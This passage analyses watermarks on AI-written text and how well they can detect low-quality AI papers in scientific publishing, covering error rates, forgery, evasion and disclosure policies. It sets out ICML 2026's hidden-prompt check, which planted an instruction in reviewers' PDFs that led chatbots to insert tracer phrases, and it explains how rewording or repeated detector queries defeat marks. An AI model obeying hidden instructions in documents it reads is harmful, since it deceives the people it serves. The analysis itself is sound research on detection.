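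A more modest defence of watermarks is that removing them takes effort. Zhang and colleagues themselves say weak watermarks can still make cheating more expensive or inconvenient. Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and to have little effect on carefully reworked text.

### Watermarks in the meaning

If rewriting changes the words but keeps the meaning, a mark in the meaning should last longer. Searching output logs for reworded text relies on a similar idea. SemField, the scheme that Gumma and colleagues propose, uses an encoder to turn each sentence into a vector, and a secret key to generate a random vector $\omega$. To write the next sentence, the model drafts 64 candidates. The software adds each candidate's vector to the sum of the vectors so far, and keeps the sentence that brings the total, $A$, closest to the direction of $\omega$.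 The detector then computes

$$Z = \frac{\omega \cdot A}{|A|}$$

For text unrelated to the key, $Z$ exceeds 2.3 about 1% of the time. A reworded sentence has nearly the same vector as the original, so $Z$ changes much less than a score based on words would.

The two versions of SemField caught 66–76% of the texts after complete rewriting, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection was only 4–11% for the word-based green list and SynthID-Text after the same rewriting. Reordering sentences has no effect on SemField, because the sum stays the same. Its detection rate was still 72–84% after 80% of the sentences were deleted. The rate dropped to 21–53% when unrelated, unmarked sentences made up 80% of the document, so a short AI passage in a human paper would remain hard to find.

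Gumma and colleagues tested only news text from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, far smaller than those most researchers use. Drafting 64 sentences to keep one would also require much more computation. Li considers two directions promising, watermarking meaning and combining watermarks with stylistic evidence, but expects technical difficulties with both.

Scientific writing is particularly hard to watermark this way because its meaning often can't vary. If the model has to report that a supplement raised the odds of liver disease by 34%, all 64 accurate candidates would have nearly the same vector, so choosing among them would add very little to the mark. A discussion section leaves more room because the model can choose which limitation or earlier study to mention. But the watermark would then influence what the paper says, which is more intrusive than influencing a choice between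 "overcast" and "grey".

The false-positive rate could also vary by subject. The 1% is an average over all possible keys, but a provider would probably use the same key for a long time, and any one key gives similar scores to texts with similar meanings. If a provider's key happened to give high scores to papers on nutritional epidemiology, the detector could flag many human-written papers in that field, even if it flagged only 1% of human writing overall.

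## Whether a positive result is reliable enough to act on

Watermarks already in use have a similar problem, because a stated false-positive rate is usually an average over all possible keys. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a provider that drew a bad key would wrongly flag one in ten human-written papers for as long as it kept that key.

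### How much depends on the key

To find out how often this happens, Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each of several text watermarks. They tested every key on 10,000 unmarked passages of 1,000 tokens from each of 11 collections, including web pages, court opinions and arXiv papers. They set the tests to flag 1% of passages and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5%. With that many passages, a sound key would exceed 1.5% by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

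On arXiv papers, 12% of green-list keys and 14% of keys for Aaronson's scheme were bad, even though the false-positive rate for both schemes averaged slightly under 1%. Bad keys occur because people reuse the same word pairs. For example, a green-list key that happens to make common nouns green after "the" raises the score of nearly everything written in English.

SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, and most runs of four tokens are rare. On arXiv papers, 0.8% of keys were bad with SynthID-Text's averaging detector, compared with 0.2% with textGrain. Both did worse on text that repeats long phrases, such as the licence notices at the top of many code files. Formulaic health papers describe their datasets in nearly identical sentences, so they may be at more risk than other papers, although the study didn't test them separately.

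### Thresholds set on the wrong kind of text

SynthID-Text also has a detector that is trained on examples to score a text. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so someone has to calibrate it by running it on a sample of unmarked text and choosing as the threshold the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. Calibration corrects for the particular key, but it works only if the texts tested later are like the sample.

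Dao and colleagues calibrated the trained detector for each key on 10,000 web passages, then tested it on other material. The table compares it with textGrain, whose threshold comes from a formula.

| Unmarked text | Trained SynthID detector: average false-positive rate | Trained SynthID detector: bad keys | textGrain: bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other web pages from the same source | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
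| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| arXiv papers | 2.0% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Emails | 10.7% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% | 4.4% |

On Python code, the worst key flagged more than 40% of unmarked passages when the target false-positive rate was 1%. On arXiv text, which matters more to journals, the rate was 2% at the same target. That isn't disastrous, but it is twice the target, and almost every key had the problem, so drawing a new key wouldn't help. At a target of 5%, the detector flagged 13% of arXiv passages. When the team calibrated on one year's web text and tested on later years, the detector deteriorated faster than any other text detector in the study.

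These figures don't describe the services that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run. Dao and colleagues used their own keys and rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report. They inferred from the SynthID-Text paper that Google uses a version of the trained detector, but they couldn't confirm this. A company could also have calibrated its detector on a much wider range of text, including code and scientific papers.

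The weakness is in the trained detector rather than the watermark. The averaging detector detects the same watermark, and its false-positive rate stayed close to 1% on every collection. It caught 97.8% of marked passages, compared with 100% for the trained detector. A provider could therefore use the more predictable averaging detector, without changing its model, when a result might be used against someone.

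Released detectors can still make errors. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. Image watermarks work differently from text watermarks, so this reveals little about error rates for text, but it shows why outside testing is useful. The Next Web calls the error rates the most important number for Claude's text watermark, because they determine how much weight an editor should give it.

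A journal could help measure false positive rates. No paper published before 2022 can contain Claude's or Gemini's watermark, so any flag on one is false. If a provider let a journal run 10,000 such papers through its detector, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 flags. The result would apply to the key in use and the journal's subject. The test would need repeating because scientific prose keeps changing.

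### A stricter threshold

For tests whose threshold comes from a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a simple remedy, which is to demand much stronger evidence. They split the 1% target into two halves of 0.5%. One half is the risk of drawing a bad key, and the other is the false-positive rate that a good key may have. Multiplying them gives the new threshold for the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high:

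$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$$

At this threshold, the test flags at most 0.0025% of unmarked text, averaged over all keys. At most 0.5% of keys can therefore flag more than 0.5% of unmarked text each, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.0025%. This guarantee doesn't depend on a calibration sample, so it still holds when the kind of text changes. Dao and colleagues also prove that no looser threshold gives the same guarantee for every possible scheme.

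In their experiments, the stricter threshold left no bad keys for any watermark it applied to. It lowered the detection rate on watermarked passages of 1,000 tokens by 0.5 percentage points for the green list, 3.3 for Aaronson's scheme and 4.4 for SynthID-Text's averaging detector, and made no measurable difference for textGrain.

The stricter threshold reduces detection much more for short passages. If the scores in OpenAI's tests on psychology passages follow a bell curve, it would cut the detection rate from 80% to roughly 19% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to roughly 46% at 400. The stricter threshold is therefore better suited to whole papers than to single paragraphs.

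The remedy also doesn't work for the trained SynthID detector, which has no formula to start from. Calibrating it to a threshold that strict would take at least 40,000 passages for each key, and the calibration would still fail on text unlike those passages. Dao and colleagues advise against using calibrated detectors where a false positive could do serious harm.

### How many flagged papers are slop

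Even an accurate false-positive rate doesn't give the chance that a flagged paper is marked, which also depends on how common marked papers are.

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, of which 3,000 contain marked text. A test that detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 2,400 marked papers and 70 unmarked ones, so about 97% of its flags would be right. If the false-positive rate were 10% instead, the test would flag 700 unmarked papers, and about 23% of all flags would be wrong. An editor would have no way to tell which of the 3,100 flags those were.

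The share also varies by field. If only 100 of the 10,000 papers contained marked text, the same test at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 80 of them and 99 unmarked papers. More than half of the flags would be wrong.

Suppose a fifth of the marked papers are slop and none of the unmarked ones are. In the first case, with 3,000 marked papers and 70 wrong flags, 480 of the 2,470 flagged papers are slop, or about 19%. Eliminating the wrong flags would raise this only to 20%. Most of the flagged papers that aren't slop were flagged because honest authors used AI too, so a better statistical test wouldn't remove them.

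A flag could still save a moderator time. In this example, 6% of all submissions are slop, and a flagged paper is about three times as likely to be slop as one picked at random. A moderator who read only the flagged papers, a quarter of the submissions, would find 80% of the slop. This generously assumes that all slop carries a mark.

### Testing a paper passage by passage

A single score for a long paper can miss one marked paragraph, so editors have a reason to test passages separately. But as with searches of an output log, each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 passages and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, the test would wrongly flag about 18% of unmarked papers, or nearly 1,300 of the 7,000 in the example. If an editor sent the passages to three companies' detectors, each paper would undergo 60 tests, and the chance of a false alarm would rise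 to 45%.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 20 tests would have a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which brings the rate for the whole paper back to about 1%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, OpenAI's detection rate for 400-token psychology passages would fall from 95% to about 75%. Fewer false positives may well be worth the missed detections, but the editor has to choose the passages and the threshold before seeing any results. Someone who tests a paper in several ways and reports only the highest score can make almost any paper look suspicious.

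Requiring two or three flagged passages also helps, though less if an author's habitual phrases happen to suit the key throughout the paper.

According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. An editor who gets a positive result can't tell whether the passage barely crossed the detection threshold or scored so high that unmarked text would match it only once in a billion times. She also can't apply a stricter threshold. Reporting a p-value for each passage would solve both problems, but it would also help someone edit a text until the detector no longer found the watermark.

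### Forged marks

False positives can also be deliberate, because someone can add a watermark to text that the model didn't write. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers had found ways to copy watermarks as well as remove them. Earp explains that someone who queries a model often enough can infer enough about its watermark to make other text appear marked.

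*DualGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence, distinguishes this from a simpler kind of forgery, in which someone alters genuine watermarked text. Providers want a watermark to survive editing, so it also survives malicious editing, and the detector attributes the altered text to the model. Unforgeable schemes aim to prevent this, but no major provider has announced one for text.

Choosing how many preceding tokens to use involves a similar trade-off. Dao and colleagues note that using more makes a mark harder to forge but easier to remove.

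Framing a rival is probably not the main danger for a journal, because the author submits the manuscript and a forger would have to change the author's own file first. The risk is greater if an anonymous accuser sends the journal a supposed earlier draft. The accuser could have had a model rewrite that draft, which would give it a genuine mark. An investigation should rely only on the file that the author submitted.

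A positive result doesn't show that the model wrote every part of a passage. Suppose a researcher has Claude draft a results section and then changes a few numbers to make the findings look stronger. The passage still tests positive, and if someone notices the false numbers, she can blame the model. The watermark can't show who wrote them, because the test applies to the passage as a whole and numbers carry almost none of the signal.

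The possibility of forgery also gives guilty authors an excuse. Few authors who claim forgery will be victims of it, but a panel has to consider the claim before punishing anyone, and may need technical help from the provider to do so.

### How much AI use a positive result shows

The score depends not only on how much of the paper AI wrote, but also on the paper's length and how much choice the model had over each word. A very high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI wrote most of the paper.

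The earlier green-list examples show how misleading this can be. If a model wrote an entire 7,500-token paper, $z$ would be about 24 for ordinary prose but about 6.9 for a mathematical paper. An ordinary prose paper of that length would also score about 6.9 if the model had written only 29% of it. An editor who ranked submissions by score would put a prose paper that was half AI-written well above a mathematical paper that was wholly AI-written.

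Testing passages separately shows roughly where the marked text is. If only the introduction is marked, the author may have wanted help with English. Marks in every section suggest that a model drafted or translated the whole paper, but don't show which. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" even as evidence that Claude processed the content, and says that someone may have since changed the text or combined it with other material.

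### A closer look or a sanction

These limits matter much less when an editor is deciding which paper to read first than when she is deciding whether to punish its author. If a flag only means that a moderator spends ten more minutes on a paper, the 70 wrong flags in the example take about 12 hours to check. A wrong flag then does no harm to a sound paper, and its author may never know about it. At a 10% false-positive rate, the checks would take about 117 hours, which wastes time but harms nobody directly.

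This holds only if someone actually examines the flagged paper more closely. If a journal rejects flagged papers automatically, or leaves them in a queue that nobody reaches, the flag works as a sanction even if the journal doesn't call it one. Telling reviewers about a flag might also make them harsher, so it may be better to give them a task, such as checking the references or rerunning the analysis. The Scholarly Kitchen warns against the related habit of treating any trust marker as a definitive statement of fact.

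A sanction such as a ban, a retraction or a report to the author's university needs much stronger evidence. Dao and colleagues cite a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over alleged AI use and who lost his appeal. When the stakes are that high, 70 wrong flags in one batch of papers is far too many. At the stricter threshold, the test would wrongly flag about 0.2 of the 7,000 unmarked papers on average. United Nations University argues that the false-positive rate partly answers the view that watermarks are useless, and this seems right for long texts with a well-designed test.

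A second test of a different kind, such as a post-hoc detector, could also make a chance error unlikely. If the watermark test wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers and the detector wrongly flags 0.1%, both would flag about 1 in 100,000, provided their errors are independent. But both would also flag a paper that an honest researcher wrote in Japanese and had Claude translate. When both tests flag a paper, we can be more certain that AI shaped the wording, but their agreement isn't evidence that the author did anything wrong.

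Establishing what the author did wrong is harder. If a journal permits AI use with disclosure, a mark is evidence of misconduct only if the author didn't disclose that use. If she declared that nobody used AI and the whole paper tests positive at a strict threshold, the declaration is probably false. But a co-author or a translation service may have used Claude without telling her. The journal should ask her about it before acting, and consider any drafts or session records she can provide.

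An accused author also needs some way to challenge the result. Earp reports Räz's worry that commercial detection could give AI companies too much power over authorship disputes, which disinterested parties should settle. A provider holds the key, runs the test and may be the only party able to explain a mistake. Rijo reports that OpenAI is keeping its detector off the public web partly because of the risk of false positives. Restricting access reduces careless accusations, but it can also prevent the author from repeating the test. She would need at least the exact passage tested, the p-value, the threshold, and the test's measured error rate on papers in her field.

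The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, expects that a watermark could become part of the evidence in a dispute about authorship or the degree of AI involvement. That is a sensible role for it, alongside drafts, data and the author's answers to questions about the work. In many cases of slop, the journal won't need to prove AI use. If a detected watermark leads an editor to check the references and five of them don't exist, she can reject the paper for that reason, and the author can't answer by disputing the watermark.

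## Whether the authors of slop would be caught

The estimate that a flagged paper is three times as likely to be slop as a random one assumed that all slop carries a mark. But authors can try to avoid a mark by choosing a different model or rewriting its text, and those producing slop have the most reason to do so. If they succeed and honest authors don't try, most of the people a test flags will be honest.

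### How different authors would respond

Paper mills would probably adapt first. A mill sells many manuscripts, so once it finds an unmarked model or a good rewriting method, it can use that for all of them. Its customers also won't keep paying for papers that journals reject.

Someone who runs an AI agent that writes and submits papers is in a similar position, even when working alone. Sending every draft through an open-weight model for rewording takes a few lines of code and a little computing per paper. They may also avoid the mark without trying, since OpenAI leaves it off by default in its API.

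Careless authors don't plan, so someone who leaves a chatbot's comments in a manuscript is unlikely to have thought about whether the text has a watermark.

Honest authors who use AI have little reason to remove a watermark. A researcher whose paper Claude has translated would gain nothing by rewording it and might introduce errors. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, used a post-hoc detector on submissions to ten cancer journals and found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI. Watermarks would therefore turn up disproportionately in papers by people writing in a second language.

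### A worked example

Suppose half of slop comes from models that mark their text, the authors leave 40% of those papers unrewritten, and a test detects 80% of the unrewritten ones. The test then catches

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 16\%$$

of slop. Suppose honest AI users choose marked models just as often but leave 90% of their papers unrewritten. The test flags 36% of those, so an honest AI user is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a slop author.

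Suppose a journal receives 1,000 slop papers, 4,000 honest papers written with AI and 5,000 written without it. The test flags 160 slop papers and 1,440 honest ones. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the papers with no surviving mark, that adds about 80 more, about 8 of them slop. About 168 of the 1,680 flagged papers are then slop, or 10%. Slop is also 10% of all submissions, so the flag doesn't help the editor find it.

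The result depends mostly on how heavily slop authors rewrite their text. If they rewrote as little as honest authors do, nearly 20% of the flagged papers would be slop, and the flag would be somewhat useful.

A slop author probably produces every paper in the same way, so submitting many papers raises the risk of being caught less than it would if each paper had an independent chance of detection. With an independent 16% chance per paper, the test would catch at least one paper in ten submissions 83% of the time. If the percentages in the example apply to authors instead, 20% of slop authors use a marked model and don't rewrite. The test would almost certainly catch them within ten papers, but it would catch the other 80% only by accident.

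### The case that a weak check is enough

The main argument for an easily defeated check is that people who make slop are often avoiding effort, so it will still catch some of them. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) describe the value of such a check as friction in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. A removable watermark can still make AI harder to misuse, much as measures against online misinformation can reduce it without eliminating it.

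The best evidence for this comes from a check on peer reviewers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers did it:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submission.
2. They hid an instruction in the submission's PDF, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include both phrases in the review.
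3. They looked for the phrases in the reviews, and a person checked every match.

The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

ICML applied the check only to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It caught 795 reviews by 506 people, 51 of whom had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers for which one of these people was both an author and the designated reviewer. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The rate among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it.

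Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check was easy to get around. Reviewers could delete the hidden text or reword the review, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Hundreds of experts, many with their own papers at stake, still failed to take simple precautions.

However, nobody knows how many reviewers took precautions. Peer reviewers are also a favourable group for such a test, because they write a few reviews as a chore and have no business that depends on evading detection. The result probably applies better to careless authors than to paper mills.

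A journal couldn't use the same trick on authors, because they write their own prompts. It worked on reviewers because they gave their chatbots a PDF that the conference had supplied. The trick also has critics. Atito, a researcher, found a hidden prompt in the copy of her paper that another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for reviewers. She told The Transmitter that the trick was a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve peer review's bigger problems. Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible".

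Some evidence about authors also supports the reply. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text before peer review substantially more often than other manuscripts, wherever the authors worked. Detectable AI text was associated with weaker papers, at least in the editors' judgement, which is more encouraging than the invented example. But the study covered submissions from 2021 to 2024, when few authors would have tried to hide AI wording from a detector. The association could weaken once journals acted on it.

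In late 2023, the cancer journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. The number of flagged reviews fell that quarter but then started rising again.

### Disclosure rules and compliance

Most journals rely on authors to say when they have used AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required disclosure. In their analysis, which Lu and colleagues cite, about 0.1% of papers disclosed AI use. He and Bu estimated that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

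The rules seem to have made little difference. AI wording grew about as fast in journals with rules as in those without. Two-thirds of the papers with AI disclosures appeared in journals with rules, roughly the share expected by chance if about 70% of journals have them. He and Bu didn't know when each journal introduced its rule, though, so some rules may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

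Most of these authors were probably hiding a permitted use of AI, because nearly all the rules allow AI help with writing and editing. He and Bu suggest that authors may worry about stricter scrutiny, or may not know how much use they have to report. At the cancer journals, which made disclosure mandatory, fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

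Compliance is much higher in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. ICLR had said it would reject papers that didn't disclose extensive AI use, which may have helped. Computer scientists may also feel less embarrassed about using AI.

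Many of these disclosure statements aren't very informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure was most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, helped develop a theory or proposed a hypothesis, but authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. The respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors didn't do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones.

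A watermark test could expose some undisclosed AI use, but it would check only part of what authors are supposed to report. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that about one in five economics working papers from July to October 2026 disclosed AI use. Of the disclosures that gave enough detail, about four in five covered coding, data work or analysis, which need not leave a trace in the prose. A post-hoc detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the papers it flagged had disclosed any. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* found more overlap in medicine, where its detector flagged 40% of the papers that disclosed AI use.

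Using watermarks to enforce disclosure wouldn't do much to reduce slop. Most of the undisclosed AI use they detected would be ordinary help with writing, and a slop author can comply by adding a sentence that discloses the use of AI.

### Rules that don't depend on provenance

Several newer rules deal with the type or number of papers, so editors can enforce them without knowing what wrote the text.

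| Rule | What triggers it | Evidence of AI use needed |
|---|---|---|
| Journals' disclosure rules | AI use that the author hasn't reported | Yes, to check the author's statement |
| arXiv's rule on computer science reviews and position papers | No prior acceptance by a journal or conference | None |
| arXiv's endorsement rule | A new author without an endorsement | None |
| arXiv's submission cap | More than two submissions in a month | None |
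| ICML's rule on related papers | An author's overlapping submissions don't cite each other | None |
| arXiv's one-year ban | Invented references or leftover chatbot comments | Yes, but it's visible in the paper |

Since October 2025, arXiv has required reviews and position papers to pass peer review before authors submit them to its computer science section, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), a post on its blog. The rule is easy to apply but affects fields unevenly. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that it could remove about half of the papers in Computers and Society but only about 3% in Computer Vision. It also doesn't cover ordinary research papers, which they estimate include far more AI-written papers than reviews and position papers do.

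Gault reports that in January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. The new rule makes it harder for one person to get around the submission cap by opening many accounts.

Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

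The cap should stop one person from using an agent to submit a hundred papers a month under one name. But it applies only to the submitter, not to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. Five slop authors who put their names on each other's papers could likewise submit ten a month together. The cap would hardly affect a paper mill, because its customers can each submit their own papers.

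October's record of 42,152 submissions also suggests that prolific submitters are only part of the problem. If the cap applied to everyone all month, at least 21,076 people submitted something. The cap might still reduce moderators' work if it removed the worst papers, but the submission total doesn't show whether it did.

The cap also affects good research. Avasthi points out that rejected submissions count towards the cap, and objects that arXiv has set the pace of science according to how much time its volunteers have. A provenance test wouldn't answer this objection, because papers from a researcher whose AI agents do sound work quickly would be marked too.

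ICML's rule seems better suited to formulaic papers. To discourage "thinly sliced contributions", ICML treats all of an author's submissions as prior work. The author must cite and discuss related submissions in each paper and supply anonymised copies of them. Someone who submitted 20 NHANES papers under a rule like this would have to show reviewers of each paper the other 19, which would reveal at least some of the tests behind each result. The rule works only within one venue, though, so the author could avoid it by sending each paper to a different journal.

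### Penalties for invented references

arXiv's ban, announced in May 2026, requires stronger evidence than a statistical test can give. According to 404 Media, Dietterich said that if authors clearly haven't checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". They lose access to arXiv for a year, and after that a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

An invented reference is more useful to an editor than a watermark in one way, because it is a fault in the paper as well as a sign of AI use. The rule doesn't penalize an honest author for having Claude translate a paper if the references are real.

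Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software can look up the references, but a person would have to confirm each case before a ban, because bibliographic databases have gaps and people also make citation errors.

The rule will probably catch fewer people over time. Susser and colleagues describe invented references as a natural watermark that will disappear as AI improves. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and found that such tools almost never invent references. An agent can also look up its own references before submitting, so the rule will mostly catch people who use older tools or don't check their references.

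### Monitoring whole literatures

Watermarks may be more useful for measuring how much AI text a literature contains than for judging single papers. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater, which can show how a disease is spreading through a community without testing each person. A preprint server could track watermarked text by field and month and use the results to set policy. Susser and colleagues see arXiv's 2025 rule on review papers as such a policy, but based on moderators' impressions instead of measurements.

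A mark too weak to identify any one paper can still show that a large collection contains marked papers. Suppose rewriting leaves marked papers with an average $z$ of 0.5, while unmarked papers average 0. At a 1% false-positive rate, a test would catch only about 3% of the marked papers. But if 10% of 10,000 papers are marked, the average score across all of them is 0.05, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. That average is five standard errors above zero, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

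Monitoring also reduces the selection problem. If a server measures only totals and punishes nobody, an author gains nothing by removing the mark from a paper. Even if a high total led arXiv to restrict a whole category, one author's evasion would barely change the total. Some authors would still rewrite to get past post-hoc detectors, and text from unmarked models would still be missing from the total. Susser and colleagues think marks from a few major providers would cover enough text to be useful, but that requires OpenAI to mark much more than its EU users' text.

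They also say that watermark detection is largely calibrated by construction, because the provider controls both the mark and the test. Results from Dao and colleagues suggest more caution, because a single key can give slightly high scores to all scientific prose, and averaging over more papers doesn't cancel that error. In the example, a key that raised the average score of unmarked papers by 0.05 would look exactly like a literature in which 10% of papers were marked. Testing papers from before 2022 would reveal most of this bias.

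Changes in how much authors rewrite are harder to correct for. Suppose 30% of papers start out with a mark, and a test detects the mark in half of them and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked papers. If more rewriting lowers detection to 40%, the flagged share falls from 15.7% to 12.7%. An analyst who still assumed 50% detection would conclude that the share of papers that started out marked had fallen from 30% to about 24%, even though only the amount of rewriting had changed.

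Researchers already make similar estimates with post-hoc detectors, without help from providers. Watermarks would add a separate figure for each provider and a test that keeps working if AI prose stops sounding distinctive. Neither method measures slop, so arXiv would have to compare the AI share in each category with something else, such as its rejection rate, to learn whether more AI text meant worse papers. A moderator would still not know which paper to read first. Susser and colleagues themselves warn that watermarks could make policymakers complacent, because they are an easy way to look responsive.

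### The access a journal would need

To screen submissions, a journal would need much more than the case-by-case detector access that providers now offer approved organisations. arXiv received about 1,360 papers a day in October. Checking them would require an automated connection to every major provider's detector that returns results before a moderator decides. The journal would also need a score for each passage, error rates measured on scientific papers, and a guarantee that the provider wouldn't keep confidential manuscripts.

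Authors shouldn't have the same access to the detector, because they could reword a paper until it passed. Susser and colleagues cite earlier work on this "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes less effective as more people can use it. Even a detector that returns only a yes or no helps someone evade it if they can query it many times. Giving access only to journals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because editors and reviewers also write papers and a paper mill needs only one cooperative insider. Limits on repeated queries, like those proposed for output logs, would also help.

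Monitoring requires less access to the detector, but it requires a representative sample of papers. Papers on arXiv are public, so either Anthropic or OpenAI could test them with its own key and publish the share that carries its mark. Neither would have to release the key or name any paper. Susser and colleagues expect providers to have little motivation to produce such evidence, but they expect less resistance to publishing totals than to labelling individual texts. A survey of public papers would leave out the submissions that moderators rejected, where slop is probably most common, so arXiv would have to supply a sample of those.
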